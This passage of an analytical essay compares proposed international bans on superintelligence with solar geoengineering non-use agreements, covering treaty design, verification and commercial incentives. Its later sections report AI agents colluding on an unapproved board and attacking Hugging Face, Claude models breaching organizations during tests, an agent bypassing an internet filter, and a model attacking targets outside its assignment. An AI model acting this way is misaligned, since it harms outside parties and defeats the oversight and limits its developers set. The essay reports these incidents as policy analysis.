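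Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these chips, and would then update the register every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Owners would keep their hardware, though some would have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely.

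The drafters chose the figure of 16 partly because, under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An unmonitored owner could therefore reach the lower threshold easily but would find the upper one impractical. The coalition would also monitor chip factories and normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

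The limits on research go furthest and would cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. The technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers in each other's countries, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Employees who reported violations could claim asylum.

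The drafters think limits on research are feasible because perhaps 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and only hundreds may be critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many of them could contribute something useful. The drafters concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and that a few people with common hardware might escape notice. They still include the limits because a cap on computation alone would fail as algorithms improved.

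A country that suspected another of a violation could ask for an explanation, due within five days. If still unsatisfied, it could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. If the council found a violation, it could require extra monitoring, call for sanctions or make the offender give up hardware.

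As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centers. It would have to explain its targets publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Members could take these actions against countries outside the agreement as well as against each other. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to remove or disable its larger groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. It could still face attack if it pursued superintelligence afterwards.

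Since the council in the MIRI draft acts only by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's executive council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries everything the technical body learns and relying on their intelligence services to watch each other. The final sanction against either country would still be an attack by the other, and since both have nuclear weapons, the promise not to retaliate would offer little protection.

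The drafters acknowledge that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead, among other drawbacks. Inspections could expose secrets, and governments could misuse their powers to monitor researchers, although the drafters think racing to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. They describe their numbers as guesses and say the earlier treaties they cite show that similar measures are politically possible, not that these ones would work. They also find it hard to predict how well verification would work.

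They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before another country caught up. The halt they propose could last decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and agreed on which methods worked.

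The researchers judged in November 2025 that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that delay could make it less effective. The plan depends on powerful AI needing large amounts of specialised hardware. By December 2026 AI models were much more capable and were doing some AI research, so the researchers' own reasoning supports the plan less than it did a year earlier.

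### What a violator would gain

A state that sprayed aerosols to cool the planet would gain little from secrecy, because the cooling would not depend on it. It could announce the programme, describe it as an emergency measure, and invite others to help pay. Because of the free-driver effect, it could also pay for the programme alone. Detection would not deter a state willing to act openly, so other states would have to make it stop. They could impose economic penalties, attack the aircraft, or release warming agents to cancel out the cooling, but the last two could start a war or damage the climate further.

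Möller and Young argue that governments could also use solar geoengineering to coerce others, by threatening to deploy it or to withhold it. They cite a British security think tank's suggestion that Russia might deploy it disruptively for political reasons. Publicity would help a government that wanted to coerce others, since a threat works only if its target knows about it. Researchers often object that nobody would use a weapon that also harmed its owner, but Möller and Young point out that nuclear states have threatened to do so for decades.

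A government that broke an AI prohibition could gain an advantage over its rivals, perhaps a larger one if they had stopped, and would benefit from secrecy until its system was ready. The temptation depends on how likely the government thinks it is to keep control of the system. If, to use invented numbers, a government values winning the race at 100 and losing control at minus 1,000, a 5% chance of losing control makes the gamble worth 95 minus 50, or 45. At 10% the gamble is worth 90 minus 100, or minus 10, so the government should stop without anyone forcing it. Two governments with the same intelligence about each other's data centers could therefore make opposite choices because they estimate this risk differently. This is why Sobel and the MIRI researchers put so much effort into persuading leaders that the danger is real.

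Everyone could see someone breaking a non-use agreement, so it would mainly need a way to stop them. An AI agreement would also have to detect the project before it was finished.

### How small risks add up

Even if each actor is unlikely to break a ban, the combined risk may be large. Suppose that each actor able to break the ban has a 2% chance of doing so in any year, and that these chances are independent. The probability that three such actors all comply for ten years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. For ten actors, it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

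Monitoring improves these odds if it leads to a response in time. The table shows how the probability of avoiding any successful breach depends on how many attempts the other parties stop.

| Attempts stopped in time | Three actors, 10 years | Ten actors, 10 years | Three actors, 30 years | Ten actors, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 13% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Half | 74% | 37% | 40% | 5% |
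| Nine in ten | 94% | 82% | 84% | 55% |

The 2% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure for either technology. Breaches would probably not be independent, because one country's violation could lead others to follow or frighten them into enforcing the rule. The table still suggests that keeping the number of capable actors small matters as much as good inspections. This supports the MIRI researchers' case for controlling chips and research before more countries can train dangerous models. Without limits on research, more actors would become capable as costs fell.

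The number of countries that could sustain a fleet of high-altitude tankers is also limited, although the aircraft would be fairly cheap for a large economy. If a non-use agreement had no end date, the risk of some country breaking it would also accumulate over the years, and worsening heat could raise each country's yearly chance of doing so.

### What one breach would cost

If a state stopped spraying, the danger would depend on how much warming the particles had masked. The planet has recently been warming by roughly a quarter of a degree Celsius per decade. Smith and Wagner's programme would halve the further growth in warming pressure, so after fifteen years it might mask about 0.2 degrees, or some eight years of warming. Stopping it then would be unpleasant but probably manageable. A larger programme that masked a full degree would be masking about four decades of warming. If it stopped,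 much of that warming could return within several years, leaving farmers and ecosystems little time to adapt.

Sustained spraying is easy to detect early, when it could still be stopped with fairly little risk. If other governments hesitated for decades, forcing the violator to stop would be much more dangerous, and the violator could argue that any attack on its aircraft would cause the rapid warming everyone feared. Even a short programme could do lasting harm to some people, since stopping the flights would not restore a failed harvest.

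An uncontrolled superintelligence might be impossible to stop. MIRI's researchers compare creating even one outside their agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and conclude that the ban must never fail. If they are right, the 18% chance of failure that remains with ten actors and good enforcement over ten years would be intolerable. But most violations of their agreement would not produce superintelligence. A training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would break the limit, yet companies have sold models trained with many more operations without a catastrophe. The low limit gives inspectors a margin to catch a violator before the danger becomes serious, although nobody knows how large that margin is.

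People who doubt that superintelligence would escape control will think a breach much less harmful. They might still fear a superintelligence that stayed under control, because the government that built it could gain a decisive military advantage, and inspections could not undo the harm to states that had complied.

### The bans that campaigners cite

Campaigners for the solar geoengineering non-use agreement mainly use the landmine treaty as a model for building a coalition without the great powers. Campaigners for a prohibition on superintelligence look to nuclear and chemical arms control, where the great powers took part and accepted inspection.

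The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest match to the MIRI draft. It has 191 parties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The treaty has survived these four failures, whereas the MIRI researchers think that even one superintelligence would be too many. Nuclear inspectors also look for materials with a physical signature, which an algorithm does not have.

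Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had factories to examine. Members declared 97 production facilities, most of which they have since destroyed under verification. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors waited outside factory gates to weigh and sometimes X-ray the vehicles that came out. That treaty was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it. Möller and Young write more broadly of the collapse of all nuclear arms control agreements. They presumably mean the limits on American and Russian arsenals, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but the trend is a poor sign for any new agreement between rivals.

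Negotiators have sometimes limited a ban to what they could check. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. A similar approach to AI would cap large training runs and leave small experiments unrestricted, which would be easier to enforce but would leave the gap the MIRI researchers fear most. Their example of a ban on a new technology is the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids using or transferring weapons designed to blind people permanently but, as they point out, does not forbid developing them. A solar agreement modelled on it would prohibit deployment and allow research, much as McLaren and Corry propose.

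Solar geoengineering has a more direct precedent in the Environmental Modification Convention, a treaty against hostile manipulation of the environment that grew out of a 1974 Soviet proposal. According to Möller and Young, the original proposal would in effect have banned solar geoengineering. The United States insisted on weaker wording, and lawyers generally do not regard the resulting treaty as an obstacle to solar geoengineering. The treaty did encourage a taboo against serious research into altering the climate, which lasted until Crutzen's appeal in 2006. The non-use campaigners hope to restore such a taboo, and this episode suggests that a norm can work for decades even when the law behind it is weak. But few governments had a strong reason to want solar geoengineering then, and they now have one because of warming.

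### Whether Washington and Beijing would join

The United States and China began a formal dialogue on AI risks in September 2026, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. The White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese text used "AI" throughout (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both governments announced a channel for warning each other about serious incidents and said they would talk again by November.

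On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. None of these aims would limit what either country could build. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

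Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi urged the two countries to make sure AI "remains under human control". Xi's phrase is broader than the military agreement and could support a ban on uncontrollable systems. It could also mean only careful management, and Beijing has not proposed a halt to training.

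During the same trip, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation, or anything else that could restrain superintelligence, and would not allow either. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that he also acknowledged some risks and called for caution. Because he uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, his position rules out the MIRI agreement and probably much weaker ones too.

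The MIRI researchers expected negotiations to start with small steps. Their plan begins with a joint declaration by the two leaders and early work on verification, followed by secure communication channels and confidential reports on powerful systems. The incident channel fits this early phase, and so would a written version of the promise about military decisions. Limits on training come only in the third stage, and by December 2026 neither government had publicly agreed to discuss them. The early steps could still lead to such limits, but arms-control talks have often gone no further than setting up hotlines.

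Disputes over chips make the later stages harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centers outside China. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that Beijing threatened countermeasures. Enforcing such rules gives American officials practice in tracking chips, which any AI agreement would need. But it also gives China reason to see chip tracking as a way of holding it back, and to build a supply chain that Americans cannot monitor.

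The United States and China have no comparable dialogue about solar geoengineering. The United States has opposed UN efforts even to assess it, while China's government has said little publicly about it. Möller and Young note that members of Congress have often used hearings to ask whether rival powers are researching the technology rather than whether it could help the climate. They add that American bases around the world would let the United States deploy from almost anywhere without anyone's cooperation, and that China's investments in foreign transport infrastructure may soon put it in a similar position. The African and Pacific governments that support non-use could sign an agreement without either country, but they could not stop either from spraying.

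## How commercial investment and dual use make AI different

The United States and China could each afford a fleet of high-altitude tankers for solar geoengineering, but neither has built one. Jeffrey Heninger studied this restraint in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study for AI Impacts, a research group that works mainly on the future of AI. He was looking for technologies that someone could have profited from but left alone because of the danger to others. If such cases exist, human-level AI might also go unbuilt even if it is feasible.

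Heninger estimates that stratospheric aerosol injection would cost $1 to $10 billion a year to run. By mid-century, he thinks, it could prevent $1 to $10 trillion a year in damage from warming. Even the lowest benefit would be a hundred times the highest direct cost. He puts the indirect costs, such as weaker solar power and possibly poorer harvests, at up to about $100 billion a year, and including them would cut that ratio to about nine. He also judges the risks "much smaller" than those of letting warming continue. The non-use campaigners would dispute his view of the risks, and if they are right, governments had better reasons to hold back than his figures imply.

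### Why nobody has built it

Heninger thinks governments have held back on solar geoengineering mainly because nobody has tested it outdoors, and that opponents have made such tests very hard to carry out. Before 2006, scientists published only one or two papers a year on the subject. Crutzen's appeal broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. But most climate scientists still opposed the technology. They write the IPCC's reports, which did not recommend outdoor experiments, and public funding agencies tended to follow their advice. When someone proposed an experiment, a few environmental groups campaigned against it, with indigenous groups where possible, until an advisory committee or a government stopped it.

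He doubts that the two standard objections would have been enough. Governments might fear that solar geoengineering would weaken emission cuts, but their climate policies were not especially rational to begin with. They might also worry that no global body exists to govern it, but large countries often pursue their own interests when international law is unclear.

His explanation fits Harvard's cancelled balloon experiment well. It is less convincing for a great power that badly wanted the technology, because an air force does not need a university advisory committee's approval. Judging by Heninger's own figures, a simpler reason may be that the incentives are weak. He thinks a large country would gain about $10 billion a year on balance, at most 1% of the benefit to the world. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less. An oil company might want to protect its market from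 climate policy, but the largest earn only $10 to $25 billion a year, and any that sprayed the stratosphere could face a backlash that shut it out of important markets.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from this study and two others by Heninger, on nuclear power and on vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. His biggest reason for doubting that anyone resisted a strong temptation is the uncertainty about who could capture the value. He is also not surprised that no government has sprayed aerosols yet, because warming has not yet become very costly and aerosols would work within months or years, so a government can wait. Both points make solar geoengineering a weaker precedent for AI than one would expect from the trillions at stake.

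Heninger also sees similarities between the two technologies. Governance is unclear or missing for both, and a single actor using either one could affect the whole world. He expected the cost to keep most actors out at first, and technical progress to let more of them in later. He expected this to happen faster for AI because computers get cheaper more quickly than aircraft.

Korzekwa doubts that a taboo would work as well on AI. Climate scientists made solar geoengineering disreputable when hardly anyone worked on it. By 2023, AI already had a large body of research, and many people had built careers in it. Bengio and Hinton have as much standing in their field as Crutzen had in his, but they called for restraint after an industry had formed around their work.

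Another of Korzekwa's lessons is that regulators tend towards caution, because they take the blame if they approve a reactor that fails but get little credit for one that runs well. In the United States and Britain, no official decides whether a company may train a more powerful model. The company's executives decide, and they would profit if it went well but share the harm with everyone else if it went badly.

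### Money arrives in solar geoengineering

Since Heninger wrote, investors have begun to invest in solar geoengineering. Stardust Solutions, which three physicists founded in 2023, had raised $75 million by May 2026 (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). About $60 million of that came in October 2025. *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025) calls this the largest funding round for any company that aims to cool the Earth with particles. According to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026), Lowercarbon Capital, the venture firm of the technology investor Chris Sacca, led the round, and the Agnelli family's investment company took part.

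Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, says the system will be ready to deploy by the end of the decade. Heatmap's *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* reports that by then the company hopes to have a factory for its particles, a medium-sized fleet of aircraft and equipment to track the particles in the air. Amyad Spector, another founder, estimates that about 2 million tons of particles would stop further warming. Yedvab promises to deploy only under governance led by governments, but the company does not specify in its published principles which governments or how many.

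For its first few years the company worked largely in secret, and scientists had to sign nondisclosure agreements before they could study its technology. In May 2026 it revealed that its particles are amorphous silica, half a thousandth of a millimetre across, and published six papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. It is also seeking patents on the particles.

Public research money has grown as well. *Who Funds and Who Pays* (Sanborn and Sapinski, 2026) found that known funding for solar geoengineering rose from under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million in 2025. Britain's ARIA awarded more than $55 million of the 2025 total. The figures leave out Stardust's $60 million round, which came after data collection ended. Many funders do not publish amounts, and Sanborn and Sapinski think the true sums are at least three to four times higher. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which published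 the study, wants the funding to stop. The count uses only public sources, so it is probably more reliable than the study's account of the funders' motives.

That account links the two technologies. More than half of the 33 philanthropic and investment funders made their money in technology, and Sanborn and Sapinski suspect that some of them want to protect their businesses from rapid cuts in energy use. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish what funders intend. They cite Sam Altman, who said at Davos in 2024 that AI would need far more energy, and that the world would probably have to "do something dramatic with climate, like geoengineering, as a Band-Aid". The remark shows that Altman expects solar geoengineering, but it is not evidence that he is funding it.

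Many researchers who want more work on solar geoengineering dislike its commercial development. Keith, who founded a carbon-capture company himself, told Heatmap that companies tend to overstate benefits and play down risks because they have to sell a product. He said companies are good at making things cheaper, but aerosol injection is already cheap, and it lacks public confidence and a better understanding of the unknown risks. Talati made a similar objection to Stardust's secrecy and patents.

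The non-use campaigners think these researchers helped to bring this about. *Solar geoengineering for profit*, a blog post that Biermann and Gupta contributed to, asks why advocates of the technology are surprised. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer, wrote on SRM360 that the $60 million was "another ratchet" towards eventual deployment. Stardust gives his view some support, because for the first time a company has substantial money to lose if governments agree never to deploy. But this financial interest is still small. When more than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 to discuss intervening in the climate, they were deeply divided over money, governance and deployment, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

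### Who gets paid

AI spending is thousands of times larger than spending on solar geoengineering. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reports that the four companies' planned capital spending was up 77% on the year before. Some of it is for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI data centers account for most of the growth. The planned total works out to about $83 million an hour, which is more than the solar geoengineering company Stardust has raised in its lifetime. Korzekwa, using a different measure, put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion in 2023.

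Customers are already paying for the results. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives the company's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at the end of July. The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* gave OpenAI's figure in August, and Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* gave a much higher one in late September. The Axios figure comes from unnamed sources and may be too high, but even the lower figure is about twice OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025.

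AI use has grown more slowly than spending on AI, and so far the companies selling it have gained more visibly than many of those buying it. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), but only 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit.

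A seller of solar geoengineering would find it much harder to charge for its product. No company can cool one country without cooling its neighbours, so everyone would get the cooling whether or not they paid. Economists call this a public good, and usually only governments buy public goods on a large scale. Stardust's 2023 investor presentation forecast about $1.5 billion a year in revenue once its system was fully deployed, which the company thought could happen by 2035. Hiar notes that the company says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking. If Heninger's estimate of the benefits is right, $1.5 billion would be between 0.015% and 0.15% of the world's gain.

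Make Sunsets has tried selling "cooling credits" to individuals who want to offset warming. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that the company has 13 months of cash left.

AI companies can refuse service to anyone who does not pay, and each customer gets a private benefit, such as a piece of software. Korzekwa predicted in 2023 that the value of AI would probably be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. But the harms he feared would also fall on people who had bought nothing. A company deciding whether to train a more dangerous model therefore weighs large private gains against a risk that it mostly shares with everyone else. A country considering solar geoengineering would also face side effects in its own territory, but it would earn no revenue to offset them.

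Investment in AI also gives people a financial reason to oppose a ban. Nvidia took in $89 billion from data centers in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. A halt to frontier training would threaten those sales, the plans of companies that build data centers, and their shareholders' savings. Hardly anyone's income depends on solar geoengineering yet. A ban on it would affect a few start-ups and some university departments, which a government could easily compensate.

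### One model, many uses

Solar geoengineering has one main purpose, cooling the planet. Möller and Young fear that governments could use it to threaten each other, but Heatmap judges that it would make a poor weapon, at least over short periods. A ban would remove the option of cooling the planet this way and little else, because the aircraft and the instruments that measure haze would keep their other markets.

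An AI model can serve many purposes because developers train it on a broad mixture of text and code, which improves many abilities together. A model that helps a chemist plan a new medicine can help someone else plan a poison. A model that can break into software can give a hospital's security team a list of weaknesses to fix, and a thief could use the same list to attack the hospital.

OpenAI faced this problem when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company judged Astra to be its first model at the "Critical" cybersecurity level, the highest in its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, while a small group of testers can use the full capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Both versions use the same underlying model, and OpenAI separated the safe product from the dangerous one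 by controlling who could get which answers.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of OpenAI's Astra with its filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software that others would install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives the figure for an earlier OpenAI model as 6.3%. The test shows that the model keeps this ability when a filter blocks its use, so anyone who stole the model or removed the filter would have it. The test does not measure how often the public version would make such attacks.

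A ban has to distinguish developing superintelligence from developing products people already use, although companies do both with the same research and often in the same model.

### Whether the useful tools could be kept

Aguirre and Miotti answer that people could keep the useful tools, because a ban would stop only attempts to build something that outperforms people and escapes their control. They are right about existing products, since none of the proposals would make current models illegal to use. Even the strict MIRI draft would let people keep running them, so programmers could go on using the assistants they had in 2026.

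Investors would still lose a lot. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking money in September at a valuation of 20 to 35 times its annual revenue, depending on which of the two revenue reports is right. Investors would only pay that if they expected much more capable products and far higher sales. A law that froze models at their present level would leave existing products on the market but destroy much of the company's value. Investors would lose less under a law that let models improve up to a clear limit well short of superintelligence, but nobody has defined such a limit.

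The campaigners' best example is narrow tools such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the protein shapes biologists need for designing drugs but cannot write an email or attack a network. Developers could build more systems like it, trained on scientific data for one task, without coming any closer to superintelligence. For much of medicine, this is a good answer to Amodei's worry about delayed cures.

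It works less well where a general model contributes by reading widely and combining ideas. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The evidence is disputed. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in The New York Times, reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If that group did most of the work, people would have lost little without Claude. If general models begin to make discoveries like this regularly, people would lose more from a ban that limited these models than Aguirre allows.

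Programming is the hardest case for the campaigners because it is one of the main things AI companies sell and also lets AI systems help build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May 2026. The programming ability that a bank pays for can also help Anthropic's researchers develop the next Claude, so every improvement Anthropic makes for the bank could also speed up the research that Casar and Sanders want to stop.

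Legislators could try to regulate how people use AI's programming ability without restricting the ability itself, as ControlAI's draft does by forbidding automated AI research. Banks could then buy better programming tools while AI laboratories faced limits on using them. But a laboratory could describe research on its next model as ordinary software maintenance, and much of it would look the same to an inspector.

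The campaigners can promise that people will keep today's tools and many narrow ones, but probably not that general models will keep getting better at programming. Yudkowsky and the MIRI researchers openly accept this loss because they think the alternative is extinction. Miotti says other AI development would continue, but he has not explained how a regulator would let programming tools improve without letting them speed up AI research.

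### Stopping in 2026

People who think superintelligence is inevitable often argue from sums like these that someone will build it because so much money is available. Grace (2022) objected in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who fear a machine that could kill everyone should at least consider preventing anyone from building it. Countries have held back from human cloning and heritable gene editing, but neither had an industry of this size behind it. Better evidence that restraint is possible in AI came in 2026, when two AI companies stopped some of their most valuable work.

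Both companies had lost control of systems they were testing. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved shared board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation would score them. On 30 July Anthropic admitted that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

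In August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted cyber tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

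OpenAI stopped again after an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI ended that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

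No law required any of this. OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the view that companies always give in to commercial pressure. The September pause also does not seem to have deterred investors, since reports of revenue near $70 billion and a $1.4 trillion valuation appeared on 29 September. Those reports rest on unnamed sources, but they suggest that a company can stop training for a while and keep selling its existing models.

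The pauses are much weaker evidence that the companies would stop for long. Each followed a failure inside the company, and its executives chose what to stop and when to start again. By Horton's definitions these were moratoriums, some of them with conditions, but each company judged whether it had met its own conditions. OpenAI's first pause interrupted its work towards an automated AI researcher, but on 6 September, before its second pause, the company repeated in *Research acceleration* its aim of building one by March 2028.

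The other companies did not pause when OpenAI did. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause, although it restricted access at first. In February, Anthropic had already dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company can easily pause for two weeks without losing its position, but over two years it would probably lose customers and staff to companies that had continued. This is why Amodei, Hassabis and many of their employees ask governments to make everyone slow down together.

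Waiting also costs more in AI because companies have already bought expensive hardware. If a company sets aside $50 billion worth of chips for training and expects them to last five years, the chips lose about $190 million in value every week, whether or not anyone uses them. The company could recover some of that by using the chips to serve customers, but it would have far more than it needed for that. Harvard's balloon team waited three years after the cancelled flight in Sweden before it gave up, and during that time it had no customers to lose and no expensive hardware standing idle.
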